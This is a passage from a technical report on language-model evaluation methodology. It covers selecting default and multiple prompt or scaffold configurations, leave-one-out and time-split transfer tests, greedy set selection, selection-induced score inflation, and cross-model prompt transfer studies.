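c1 was chosen for its average score on these models, so that average does not show how well it will do on new ones. For a fair test, the evaluator has to hold out one model, select a default using the other models' scores, and then check how the held-out model scored under that default. Repeating this for every model gives an average transfer loss.

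In the small example, the team would choose c2 if B were left out, and B would score 30 instead of the 80 it could have scored. If A were left out, the team would choose c3, and A would also lose 50 points. In the full table, each model loses only 20 points under c1. The test therefore measures the method of choosing a configuration more than it measures c1, and the method is unreliable here because two models are too few to represent future ones.

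With more data, the method can work well. Gijsbers and colleagues selected constant defaults using all but one of their datasets and scored them on the one left out, using predictions from past runs instead of new runs. On their scale from 0 to 1, the selected defaults for decision trees averaged 0.925, while the better of the defaults in two popular software packages averaged 0.792. The selected defaults scored higher for five of the six algorithms. The exception was the support vector machine, for which the packages already had a carefully designed formula. There, the selected defaults scored 0.860 against 0.882.

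Choosing the default again with one model left out shows whether the choice depends on that model. It also shows how much performance a new model would lose under the default if it resembled the models in the table. This test tends to make the default look better than it is, because models closely related to the omitted one remain. For example, an evaluator who leaves out Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 but keeps Claude Sonnet 5 may in effect still be selecting a configuration for Opus.

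A stricter test leaves out all the models from one developer. This shows whether the default suits models whose training had less in common with the rest. It may be too pessimistic about a developer's next release, because the evaluator usually has results for that developer's older models. It also gives few data points. The six models in the EvoX comparison come from only five developers.

In the third test, the evaluator selects a default using only models released before a cut-off date and scores it on models released afterwards. This test comes closest to how evaluators use a default, and it can reveal a general change in how models work, which the other tests hide by mixing old and new models. The configurations also need to predate the cut-off. For example, a test with a June cut-off can't include a prompt written in August to fix a problem that first appeared in a July model. The evaluator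 should also repeat the test with several cut-off dates, because one unusual half-year could otherwise determine the result.

### Two studies that come close

To check how much their scaffold comparison depended on each model, Zhang and colleagues removed one model at a time and recalculated each scaffold's advantage over the average of the other five scaffolds. Without Claude Sonnet 5, the advantages of Pi and Claude Code shrank by 1.9 and 1.8 points, while Prime Agent gained 2.4. Without GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Codex lost 1.5 points. EvoX's advantage of about 3 points stayed positive every time, but it fell by 1.5 points without GLM-5.3 and by 1.1 without Kimi K3. A scaffold can keep a positive advantage over the average without ranking first, and EvoX led Pi by only 0.3 points overall.

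This tests how much the ranking depends on which models are included. To test a default, Zhang and colleagues would have had to choose the best scaffold on five models and then score it on the sixth. They also didn't leave out a whole model family or a later generation, and they were testing their own product.

Their scores show that a default's rank can be a poor guide to its transfer loss. Codex has the lowest overall average of the six, 49.6 percent, yet it is the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra, at 80.2 percent. A team that used EvoX as its default would get 78.5 percent from Astra, a transfer loss of 1.7 points, or about two tasks. A team could lose far more on GLM-5.3 if its earlier results had led it to a scaffold other than EvoX, because EvoX beats the average of the others on that model by 10.7 points.

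*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, uses a proper time-ordered design for a different problem. When all strong models solve a benchmark's easy questions, their scores no longer distinguish them. The researchers asked whether the way a model solves easy questions shows how well it would do on hard ones. In their best method, a language model reads two correct solutions to the same question and judges which came from the more capable model. They calibrated the method on seven or eight models from one half-year and applied it to eight models from the next.

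For models released in late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error of the estimates was 0.26, on a statistical scale of ability. Assuming that each new model was as able as the average earlier one gave an error of 1.37. But when the researchers repeated the exercise on older releases, the method failed in early 2025, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, entered the sample. In mathematics, its error rose from 0.11 for models from late 2024 to 3.97 for the next group, slightly worse than the simple assumption. The error was 0.24 for the three models in that group without such reasoning, but 6.20 for the five reasoning models, because the judge rated all of them far too low. The error of a cruder method, based on features such as the length of the solution, rose from 0.42 to 578.

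None of the late-2024 models the researchers used for calibration was a reasoning model. Leaving out one model at a time could not have exposed the problem, because each model left out resembled the ones that remained.

The study shows that a method can predict well from one half-year to the next in some periods, with recalibration each time, and still fail badly when models change in kind. It doesn't measure how much a default elicitation setting loses on later models, because it selects no prompt, scaffold or budget. In a side result, removing the strongest models from the calibration group worsened the estimates much more than removing the weakest. If default configurations behave similarly, which the study doesn't show, a team with room for only a few past models in its table should keep the most capable ones.

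The same design would work for a default configuration. A team would select the default using results from one half-year's models, run its whole collection on the next half-year's releases and record the transfer loss for each. It would also need a simple baseline, such as plain ReAct on every model, to show whether using the results table had improved the choice.

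## How a set of configurations is chosen and used

An evaluator who can test a new model in two or three configurations can keep a short list, try each one, and use whichever suits the model, instead of relying on a single default. In the earlier example, model A scored 80 under c2 and 30 under c3, while model B scored 30 under c2 and 80 under c3. A team that ran both configurations would get 80 from either model, while c1, the best single default, gets only 60.

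Two configurations with high averages may still make a poor list if they succeed and fail in the same places. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *More Programs or More Rolls?*, give a formula for how much the better of two configurations in each case gains over the better one overall. If d is the difference between their scores in a case,

gain = ½ × (average of |d| − |average of d|).

For c2 and c3, d is +50 on model A and −50 on model B, so the gain is ½ × (50 − 0) = 25 points, from 55 to 80. For c1 and c2, the gain is 10 points. If one configuration is better in every case, the gain is zero, however much its lead varies. So a new scaffold that trails the old one by 2 points on some tasks and by 40 on others doesn't belong on the list.

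The list also has to stay short. Kayali and Wang (2022), in *Mining Robust Default Configurations for Resource-constrained AutoML*, studied the same problem for software that automatically configures conventional learning algorithms. They found that no single configuration was acceptable on all their datasets, but that keeping the best one for every past dataset led to overfitting, since a configuration can be excellent on one dataset and poor on all the others. They therefore looked for a few configurations that each do well where others do poorly.

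### Greedy selection

With the results table from the previous section, the value of a set S is

F(S) = (1/N) × Σ max q(m, t, c),

where the maximum runs over the configurations c in S and the sum runs over the N pairs of a past model and a task. This counts only the best score in each pair, so a configuration can fail badly in some pairs at no cost if another member does well there. An evaluator who wants one configuration per model, not per task, first averages each model's scores over its tasks and then takes the maximum. In the example both versions give the same values:

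| Set | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| c1 and c2 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| c1 and c3 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| c2 and c3 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The usual way to build a set is greedy selection, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the configuration that raises F the most. Here it takes c1 first, because c2 and c3 each average only 55. Adding either c2 or c3 next raises the average to 70. The best pair, c2 and c3, reaches 80, but greedy selection can't find it because it never drops c1.

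A team with 20 configurations could avoid this by checking all 1,140 possible sets of three, since each check only requires arithmetic on the table. Exhaustive search becomes impractical with many more candidates. For example, there are about 370 billion ways to choose 6 configurations out of 256.

Even for a small collection, greedy selection also has the advantage of producing an ordered list that starts with the best single default. An evaluator can run the configurations in order and stop early, for example after two, if time runs out.

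Kayali and Wang use a variant that puts more weight on bad cases. They measure how far the set's best member falls behind a fully tuned configuration and count only the part of this shortfall that exceeds a target, so an excellent result in one case can't make up for a poor one in another. With a target of 20 points, the method would stop at c1, which is exactly 20 points behind the best configuration on both models. It also stops when another member would bring only a small improvement, to avoid fitting the set too closely to past cases.

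Kayali and Wang break ties by choosing the set with the lower average shortfall. That doesn't help here, because c2 and c3 would both leave an average shortfall of 10 points. The team might reasonably pick c3 if B is the newer model.

### What the greedy guarantee covers

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, analysed how far greedy selection can fall short of the best set of the same size. For a set of k members the guarantee is

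F(greedy set) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) × F(best set) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × F(best set),

where 1 − 1/e is about 63 percent. For a pair the first bound is 75 percent, or 60 points in the example, and greedy selection reached 70.

To prove this, suppose the best set of k members is G points ahead of the greedy set. Adding all its members to the greedy set would close the gap, so at least one of them must close G/k or more by itself. Greedy selection always takes the largest gain, so it closes at least that much. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and after k steps less than 1/e of the original gap remains.

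This argument requires that adding a member never lowers F and that a configuration adds no more to a large set than to any smaller set within it. Both conditions hold when F takes the highest score from a fixed table. They can fail if the evaluator chooses a member using one batch of runs and scores it using another, because a new member may look best in the first batch by luck and then do worse in the second. *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2020) kept the guarantee by building its set directly on the final test scores of past datasets, which was legitimate because it evaluated the set on other datasets.

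The guarantee also depends on which score counts as zero. If every configuration scores between 70 and 90, then 63 percent of 90 guarantees a score of only about 57, which any single configuration would beat. Feurer and colleagues instead measure improvement from the worst score on each dataset, so greedy selection achieves at least 63 percent of the possible improvement. If it selects five times as many configurations, it achieves at least 99 percent of the improvement possible with the best set of the original size.

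The guarantee covers only the past table, and it is the same whether the team chose c2 or c3 to break the tie. The new model from the previous section scored 50 under c1, 40 under c2 and 62 under c3. If the team chose c2, the pair's best score on this model is 50, no better than c1 alone. If it chose c3, the best score is 62.

A set that does better on past models can do worse on a new one. Suppose another new model scores 50, 40 and 45 with c1, c2 and c3. The best pair on past models, c2 and c3, led the single default, c1, by 20 points in the table, but on this model the pair scores 45 and the default scores 50. A greedy pair avoids this loss because it contains c1, but it takes twice as many runs as the default alone.

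Extending the guarantee to new cases requires assuming that they come from the same source as the old ones. In *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback*, Neoh, Teh and colleagues (2026) calculate how many past cases are enough when an AI system either solves a task or doesn't. To choose three systems out of 20, their formula gives about 1,430 tasks. With 95 percent confidence, the greedy set's success rate on new tasks would then be at least 63 percent of the best set's, minus 10 percentage points. This is a worst-case calculation, so fewer tasks may be enough in practice. But it assumes that cases are drawn independently from one unchanging population, and successive AI models don't meet that assumption.

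### Learned sets of defaults in conventional machine learning

Researchers have tested this approach most thoroughly on hyperparameters. Wistuba, Schilling and Schmidt-Thieme proposed ordered sets of defaults in 2015, but their method needed results for a full grid of settings on every past dataset, and they tried it on only two algorithms. In *Learning Multiple Defaults for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), Pfisterer, van Rijn and colleagues made the approach practical for larger problems and tested it on six algorithms.

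Pfisterer and colleagues took past results from OpenML, a public database of machine-learning experiments. For three algorithms they had about a million results on 38 datasets, and for the other three about 137,000 results on 100 datasets. The settings were random, so not every setting had been tried on every dataset. To fill the gaps, they trained a surrogate model for each dataset to predict how well any setting would do there. They then put the datasets on a common scale and used greedy selection to minimise the median error of the best setting in the set.

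To test the method, they left out one dataset at a time, learned sets of 1 to 32 defaults from the others and ran these on the omitted dataset. The final scores came from real runs instead of the surrogate models, and from data they had not used to pick a member of the set. They compared the sets with random search, which tries settings at random, and with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next.

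The learned sets often did as well as random search did with four to eight times as many tries. For decision trees and elastic net, a type of regression, four defaults were enough to beat random search significantly. Random forests gained little, perhaps because their performance depends less on the settings. Bayesian optimisation with 32 tries often ranked among the best methods, and sets of four to eight defaults were competitive with it. The paper's conclusion that defaults "consistently outperform the other strategies" is stronger than these results support.

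For some algorithms, performance barely improved with more than eight defaults. Pfisterer and colleagues suggest that the defaults added later fit a few past datasets instead of a general pattern. They also compared greedy selection with an exact search for the best set, using 256 settings of a support vector machine and at most six defaults. Both methods performed about equally well on the datasets left out of the selection, so finding the exact best set for the past datasets had little practical value.

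Feurer and colleagues built a list of 32 configurations from 208 datasets and tested it on 39 others. Their software ran through the list and then spent any remaining time on Bayesian optimisation. With a limit of ten minutes and their simplest way of checking candidates, the average normalised error was 3.70, against 5.98 without a list. An earlier version of the software, which started from settings that had worked on the most similar past datasets, had an error of 5.29. With an hour to search, the differences were smaller (3.08, 3.84 and 3.98), but the fixed list still did best.

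A list can also save time when only one of its configurations is run. Kayali and Wang choose that configuration for a new dataset by finding the most similar past dataset, based on the numbers of rows, columns and classes and the share of numeric columns. For most datasets, configurations transferred better between similar ones, but for a few the relationship was reversed.

### What changes with language models

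Someone evaluating language models has far fewer independent cases. A table of ten models and 100 tasks has 1,000 model-task pairs, but only ten examples of how configurations suit different models. Choosing a set of configurations instead of a single one doesn't solve this problem. If the team in the small example had tested only model A, greedy selection would have chosen c2, and nothing in the results would have justified adding c3, the configuration that suits model B.

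Gijsbers and colleagues note that earlier work on reusing hyperparameters supports the assumption that good settings carry over for many datasets. That evidence doesn't cover prompts and scaffolds moving between generations of AI models. Missing results are also harder to estimate because two prompts or two scaffolds have no obvious midpoint, whereas a surrogate model can interpolate between tree depths of 5 and 10.

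Complementary configurations may be rarer too. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), which selects combinations of a model and a prompt, observes that one model's answers to different prompts are typically more alike than different models' answers to the same prompt. An evaluator has to keep the model fixed, so a list that varies only the prompt may offer less variety than it seems to.

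Randomness is the most troublesome difference. Neoh and colleagues assume that a system always gives the same result on the same task. This saves many runs, because after choosing the first member, they need to test other candidates only on the tasks it failed. If the first member solves 120 of 200 tasks, each candidate needs 80 runs. A candidate that solves 20 of those 80 tasks raises the share of tasks solved by 10 percentage points.

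This shortcut can be misleading with a language model. Suppose a configuration has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 200 tasks, and the evaluator reruns it on the roughly 100 tasks that it failed. It will solve about 50 of them, so the rerun appears to add 25 percentage points even though the configuration is the same.

### How taking the best score inflates the result

Suppose an evaluator runs five configurations on 50 tasks, and all five are in fact identical, with a true success rate of 50 percent on every task. The result depends heavily on how they pick the best:

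| How the evaluator picks | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One configuration for all 50 tasks, one run per task | about 58% |
| The best configuration for each task, one run per task | about 97% |
| The best configuration for each task, averaged over three runs | about 82% |

The 58 percent comes from the same selection effect as choosing the luckiest of several prompts. Picking a configuration separately for each task inflates the score much more, because a task counts as solved if any of the five runs succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − 0.5⁵. That probability is pass@5, and it is not evidence that the five configurations have different strengths.

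The noise also affects which configurations are chosen for the set. High scores raise F but low scores don't reduce it, so a configuration with only one run per task is more likely to look exceptional by chance than one with ten. For a fair comparison, every cell in the table needs the same number of runs. When runs are scarce, it is safer to choose one configuration for a whole model than one for each task.

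### Eight generated scaffolds against nine identical copies

Xu and colleagues tested how much of a set's apparent advantage comes from repeated attempts. They used GLM-5.3-Flash as the solver throughout and had six other models write Python scaffolds for it. This produced 35 working scaffolds, and they drew eight at random from those that used few model calls. Some of the eight asked for several solutions and took a vote, while others had the solver check or revise a draft. A baseline that asks for one solution completed the set of nine. As a control, they made a second set of nine copies of this baseline.

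They ran all members of both sets three times on problems from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics questions, and analysed the 386 problems with complete results. For each set, they averaged each member's three runs, took the highest average on each problem and compared the total with that of the best single member. The set with the generated scaffolds had an apparent advantage of 2.33 points. The set of identical copies had an apparent advantage of 2.16 points, although its true advantage was zero.

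The generated scaffolds differed from the baseline in highly repeatable ways, but most of the differences were weaknesses. On 100 problems, at least one scaffold did worse than the baseline in all three runs. Scaffolds did better in all three runs on only one problem, and only because of formatting. The correct answer was 12, and both the baseline and the scaffolds had answered "12th grade", but the scoring program extracted the number only from the scaffolds' version.

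The imbalance between 100 and 1 is partly due to how easy the test was. The baseline averaged 95.85 percent and solved 380 of the 386 problems at least once in three runs, so a scaffold could beat it in all three runs on at most six problems. Of those six, the eight scaffolds together solved only the one with the formatting difference.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the differences could be used to raise scores. They chose the best member for each problem from two runs and scored it on the third. Compared with using a single member for all problems, chosen from the same two runs, this gained 0.10 points for the generated set and 0.35 for the copies. They also trained a selector on 100 separate problems to pick a member based on the question's wording. It picked the baseline every time, so it gained nothing.

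Finally, they compared the sets with equal numbers of runs, counting a problem as solved if any run succeeded. With 27 runs per problem, both sets reached 98.70 percent. All the generated scaffolds can request more than one solution or check in a run, so they probably used more computation than the baseline copies over the same number of runs.

The scaffolds may still have had useful specialities that the test missed. The researchers simulated a set in which two of nine members were each much better on half the problems, so that choosing the best member for each problem would gain 17.5 points. Their test detected this advantage in none of the simulations with three runs per problem and in all of those with ten. Even with 20 runs, it missed most advantages of up to about 4 points. The experiment also covers only one solver and one set of cheap scaffolds, which had not been selected to complement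 each other.

In a separate study on BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, Xu and colleagues found that different code often made little difference in practice. Six of 12 generated programs described a retrieval or self-checking step that they didn't contain. A hand-supplied scaffold was meant to repair failed queries, but in the ten tasks they examined, the repair step never started because every first query ran without an error, even though some gave wrong answers. An evaluator who wants variety should therefore check the transcripts to confirm that the configurations act differently.

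The baseline itself varied more on this benchmark. Even at temperature 0, three runs differed on 58 of 400 questions. Together they solved 6.5 points more than the best single run.

### Running and scoring the set

The simplest protection against inflated scores is to choose a configuration with one batch of runs and score it with another. In the example with five identical configurations, the evaluator would still pick the one that scored highest by luck, but its expected score on the new runs would be 50 percent. If the suite is large enough, the new runs should also use separate test tasks, as with a hand-tuned prompt.

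An evaluator can also drop weak configurations early. Feurer and colleagues tried successive halving, which gives every candidate a small budget, then gives a larger budget to only the best fraction. An evaluator could run four configurations on ten development tasks, run the best two on 20 more, and score only the winner on the test tasks. Successive halving can eliminate a configuration that needs a large budget to do well, and Feurer and colleagues found no clear evidence that the method improved their results on average.

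A comparison between a set of configurations and the single default should give both the same budget. If the set has three members and each makes four attempts at a task, the default should get 12 attempts. Otherwise the set may score higher only because it tries more often. Equal numbers of attempts can still use unequal amounts of compute if one scaffold makes five model calls per attempt and another makes one, so matching total tokens or spending is better.

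An evaluator can measure how much gain the selection procedure produces by itself by testing identical copies of the default configuration. The evaluator labels three copies as if they were different configurations, then selects and scores them exactly as in the real set. If the real set gains 6 points over the default and the copies gain 5, only about 1 point can come from the configurations, and the evaluator needs enough runs to distinguish even that from noise. With three configurations, 40 tasks and ten runs of each configuration per task, the real set takes 1,200 runs and the copies take another 1,200.

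## Whether prompts carry over to other models

A list of past configurations is useful only if they still work on a model that wasn't used to choose them. Prompts are the easiest part of a configuration to test this way, because an evaluator can give the same text to any model without changing the rest of the setup. Researchers have run such tests with prompt changes ranging from a missing colon to a page of advice.

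### Formatting that keeps the meaning

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied the smallest changes to prompts. They wrote a grammar that varies a prompt's format but keeps its wording. It can change the capitalisation of a label such as "Passage", the punctuation after it, the spacing between fields and the numbering of answer options. They tried these formats on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples in each prompt. Most of the models were early open-weight ones from the Llama 2 and Falcon families.

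Sclar and colleagues tested ten random formats per task and found a median gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst format. The largest gap was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4 to 83 percent when the model's answer was taken to be the option to which it assigned the highest probability. When they scored the text the model wrote instead, accuracy was 61 percent with the colons and 33 percent without them.

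The prompt format that worked better on one model often worked worse on another. When one format beat another on Llama-2-7B, it also did so on Llama-2-13B 57 percent of the time and on Falcon-7B 56 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the order held in only 61 percent of cases. Near-ties pull these figures towards 50, so large differences may carry over somewhat better.

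This is a problem for anyone who compares models under one arbitrary format. As with unequal elicitation effort, the comparison is off by the difference between the format's effects on the two models. In the study, a task's accuracy typically had a standard deviation of about 4 points across formats. If scores follow a normal distribution, an order of formats that holds across models 57 percent of the time corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2 between the two models' scores, so the error in the comparison has a standard deviation of about 5 points. That would rise to 5.7 if each model had its own random format, so sharing a format removes little of the error. These errors partly average out over a suite of many tasks.

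Format changes can still reverse the ranking of two models on a single task. In comparisons of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, when one model led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a different format 14 percent of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76 percent of those reversals. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range of scores over plausible formats.

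They also found that small formatting changes give little guidance in the search for a better format. When they changed one formatting detail and then another, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, about what chance would produce. An evaluator who improves formatting one detail at a time can easily get stuck on a format when better ones exist.

Newer models may be less sensitive to prompt format, but the evidence is limited. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only proprietary model in the study, had a median gap of 6.4 points over 320 formats, against 17.1 for Llama-2-70B, although the two models had different scoring rules. The six system prompts that Meta compared on Code World Model also made only a modest difference, but they were a small sample and differed in wording as well as layout.

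### How to read a transfer matrix

Larger changes usually come from a prompt optimizer, a program that generates new prompts, scores them on training examples and keeps the better ones. To build a transfer matrix, researchers optimize a prompt for each model, run every prompt on every model, and record how far each score moves from the same model's score under the original prompt. Here is an invented example with two models:

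| | Run on A | Run on B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimized for A | +8 | −2 |
| Prompt optimized for B | +3 | +4 |

The diagonal entries, +8 and +4, are each model's gains from the prompt fitted to it. The other two entries are the effects of using the other model's prompt. B's prompt helps A, but A's prompt harms B. A symmetric measure of the models' similarity can't predict this difference.

A's prompt has the biggest gain on the diagonal, but B's prompt is the better default because its average gain is 3.5 points, compared with 3 for A's. A's prompt is 5 points better than B's on model A and 6 points worse on model B. If the team has only these two prompts, making B's the default therefore gives model A a transfer loss of 5 points. Without a model-configuration interaction, the difference between the prompts would be the same on both models.

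If researchers pick each prompt by its score on the test items, the selection effect inflates the diagonal entries. It can also inflate the other entries if the prompt happens to suit those items.

### Chess prompts on eight models

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, built a matrix from chess puzzles. The model receives a position as text and a list of legal moves, and must choose a move. A puzzle counts as solved only if the model finds every move of the solution. All models started from the same instruction, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The study used six optimizers to improve this instruction on 559 training puzzles and tested the results on another 559.

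Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimizer. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3 to 33.9 percent. This put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2, which had both scored about 32 percent under the original instruction and gained little or nothing from optimization. These three models would therefore rank differently under a shared plain prompt than under prompts tuned to each.

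To test transfer, Lesort and colleagues ran the best prompt found for each of seven models on all eight models. They had no prompt for the eighth, Luna, because no optimizer had found a better prompt for it. Performance improved in 31 of the 49 pairings of a model with another model's prompt, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in 2.

The prompt optimized for Jev 1.13, a system that picks a move from the list instead of writing text, transferred best. It improved the scores of all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points, although Jev itself solved only 7 percent of the puzzles with the original instruction. Only 24 of the remaining 42 pairs improved. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had the largest gain on its own model, lowered the scores of five of the seven others.

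The counts weight tiny and large improvements equally. The pairs also aren't independent, since one good prompt can add seven improvements. Lesort and colleagues selected the seven prompts by their best single run on the test puzzles, so some of the gains may be specific to those puzzles.

### A test where borrowed prompts slightly hurt

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (June 2026) reported a less encouraging matrix. They mainly studied whether researchers can use an open model to explain a closed one, and the prompt test was a side experiment. They used 11 models, including four sizes of Qwen 2.5, several Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The task came from ANLI, a collection of deliberately difficult reading questions in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither.

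An optimizer called GEPA, which rewrites a prompt in response to a model's failures, produced one prompt for each model. Borrowing another model's prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% across the 110 model pairs, or about 6 of the 400 test items. On average, a model gave the same answer under a borrowed prompt as under the original one for 90.4% of the items. The gains and losses among the other 38 or so answers mostly cancelled out.

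With so few changed answers, a single entry in the matrix has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, so a gain or loss of 2 points could easily be chance. The largest change was in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, by far the smallest model, which changed 46 percent of its answers when given the prompt for Llama 4 Maverick.

Chlenski and colleagues also measured how a new prompt shifted each model's relative confidence in the answers, item by item. For ten prompts they gave every model, the shifts in one model explained on average only about 9 percent of the variation in another's. Models from the same family didn't reliably shift in more similar ways, since the figure was about 20 percent among the Llama models but only 3 percent among the Qwen models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had similar confidence under the same prompt (an r² of 0.84), but the r² for their shifts was only 0.095. The figures for closed models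 are less certain because the services that host them don't always return a probability for every answer. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a prompt that worked on an older model will work on a new one because the two models give similar answers.

### Why the two matrices differ

Several features of the experiments could explain the difference:

| | Lesort and colleagues | Chlenski and colleagues |
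|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One sentence with no chess advice | An instruction that names the three possible answers |
| Task | Find every move of a chess solution | Choose one of three labels |
| What counts as the answer | For most models, the move they write, in a set format | The probabilities of the labels as the next word |
| Optimizers | Six, with the best single run for each model | GEPA only, for 20 steps |
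| Summary of transfer | Number of pairs that improved | Average change in accuracy |

How well an optimized prompt carries over probably depends a lot on the original prompt. A one-sentence prompt leaves room for advice that could help almost any model, such as checking captures and threats before quieter moves. The reading task is easy to explain in full, so an optimizer has little general information to add and may instead correct one model's particular mistakes. Chlenski and colleagues also read the label probabilities directly, so the optimizer couldn't make easy gains by fixing badly formatted answers.

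The studies also differ in their optimizers and in how they selected results. Lesort and colleagues chose the best result from several methods and runs, which makes both real and chance improvements more likely to appear. GEPA alone doesn't explain the contrast, since it improved average accuracy for six of the eight chess models.

The two summaries are also compatible, since a matrix can have more improvements than losses and still have a negative average if the losses are larger. No experiment has varied the original prompt while holding the task and optimizer fixed, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the original prompt. If an evaluator's default prompt already explains the task and the answer format, the situation is closer to the second experiment, and prompts borrowed from other models will probably help less than the chess results suggest.

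### Prompting techniques on successive versions

The models in both matrices are roughly contemporary, but an evaluator usually carries a prompt from an older model to its successor. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested general prompting techniques on three pairs of model versions. All six models are old by 2026 standards, and none is a reasoning model.

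The models had to write Python functions from real software projects, and tests checked whether the functions worked. The plain prompt contained only the task. The others added two examples of the function's input and output, a request to reason step by step, a request to express that reasoning in code, or a "contrastive" set of correct and incorrect worked explanations. The table gives the average number of tasks solved out of 195, over three runs:

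| Model | Plain | Two examples | Step by step | Reasoning in code | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 72.3 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | 80.7 | 75.7 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 90.3 |

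Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a prompting technique changes differently across generations in different model families. They suggest that newer GPT models already do much of what explicit prompting used to get them to do. Consistent with this, the gain from two examples fell from 8.3 tasks on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2.3 on GPT-4o. But the gain from the contrastive prompt was 7.7 tasks on GPT-4o, slightly more than on its predecessor, so the pattern doesn't hold for every technique.

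These counts also allow a small test of whether a technique chosen on older models works on their newer versions. Including two examples in the prompt was the best technique on average across the older models, with 77.7 tasks against 73.8 for the plain prompt. It also beat the plain prompt on all three newer models, by 1.7, 9.3 and 2.3 tasks. The contrastive prompt was better still on all three, so the transfer loss from using two examples was 3.0 tasks for Qwen2.5, 0.3 for Mistral-Large and 5.3 for GPT-4o, or between 0.2 and 2.7 percentage points.

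The losses are small, so chance could explain much of them, and picking the best of five noisy scores exaggerates them. Rudyk and colleagues report only descriptive statistics. They ran the same tasks on the older and newer models, so this calculation tests transfer to new models but not to new tasks. The newer Mistral model is also much larger than the older one, with 123 billion parameters against 7 billion, so that comparison mixes the effects of version and size. The Qwen models are the same size, which makes theirs the cleanest comparison.

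The experiment partly repeats one by Khojah and colleagues (2025), which also tested GPT-4o. On the same 195 tasks, GPT-4o solved 47.7 percent with the plain prompt in the original experiment and 42.3 percent in the repeat. With two examples in the prompt, the two results differed by 8 points. Both differences are larger than the effect of any technique in the table, although the two runs should have been the same test, and this is a further reason for caution.

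### Which content is likely to carry over

A prompt can give a model information it needs but lacks, such as the units of an input or the answer format the test expects. Any model that can follow the instruction should benefit, unless it would have guessed correctly anyway. A prompt can also correct a habit of one model, for example by telling it not to stop at the first plausible answer. A model without that habit gains nothing and may run needless checks.

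The coding results fit this distinction fairly well. The two examples added to the task description by showing what the requested function should do, and they helped five of the six models. The request to reason step by step contained no information about the function and helped only Mistral-7B.

Examples don't always contain missing information, though. In the chess experiment, one optimizer added only solved puzzles, which contain no information about the position the model has to solve. Its prompts usually made results worse, and Luna fell from 31.7 to 23.2 percent. Examples also made up about 78 percent of the text in the best prompts for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. That may be why its prompt transferred badly, but Lesort and colleagues analysed the prompts from each model's best optimizer, which may not include the prompt they transferred.

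Answer format also seems to matter. When Sclar and colleagues scored the text that models wrote, accuracy correlated with the share of responses that contained any valid option, at 0.64 to 0.76 for the Llama 2 models and above 0.9 for the Falcon models. Much of the apparent effect of formatting therefore came from whether the model gave a usable answer at all. A clear instruction about answer format might have fixed this on every model, but the experiment varied only the layout.

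The prompt optimized for Jev helped every other model, even though Jev can choose only from the legal moves and its optimizer therefore had no invalid answers to correct. The prompt's general chess advice is a plausible reason. But Jev got its best average result from GEPA, whose prompts also contained formatting rules and assigned the model a role, and these may have helped the other models.

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GRACE, a prompt optimizer that tries to remove overly specific content. At each step, GRACE shows a language model three successes and three failures and asks it to revise the prompt. It keeps the revision only if it scores higher on separate validation examples. After five rejections in a row, GRACE shortens the prompt and replaces narrow rules with more general ones. On five difficult reasoning tasks, it raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-V3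 from 77.5 to 94.1 percent.

Shi and colleagues then ran the DeepSeek-V3 prompts on other models and report that GRACE's prompts transferred better than those from competing optimizers. This fits the idea that general content carries over, but GRACE's prompts were also better on DeepSeek-V3, so the shortening may not be why they transferred better. Ranking the optimizers also doesn't measure how much of the gain carries over, because a prompt can outperform the others on a new model and still lose most of its original gain.

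All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would separately remove the answer format, the task information and the corrections of particular mistakes from one optimized prompt, and run each version on every model. If the distinction is right, removing either of the first two should lower most models' scores by similar amounts, while removing the corrections should mainly lower the score of the model the optimizer wrote them for.

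### Adapting a prompt to a new model

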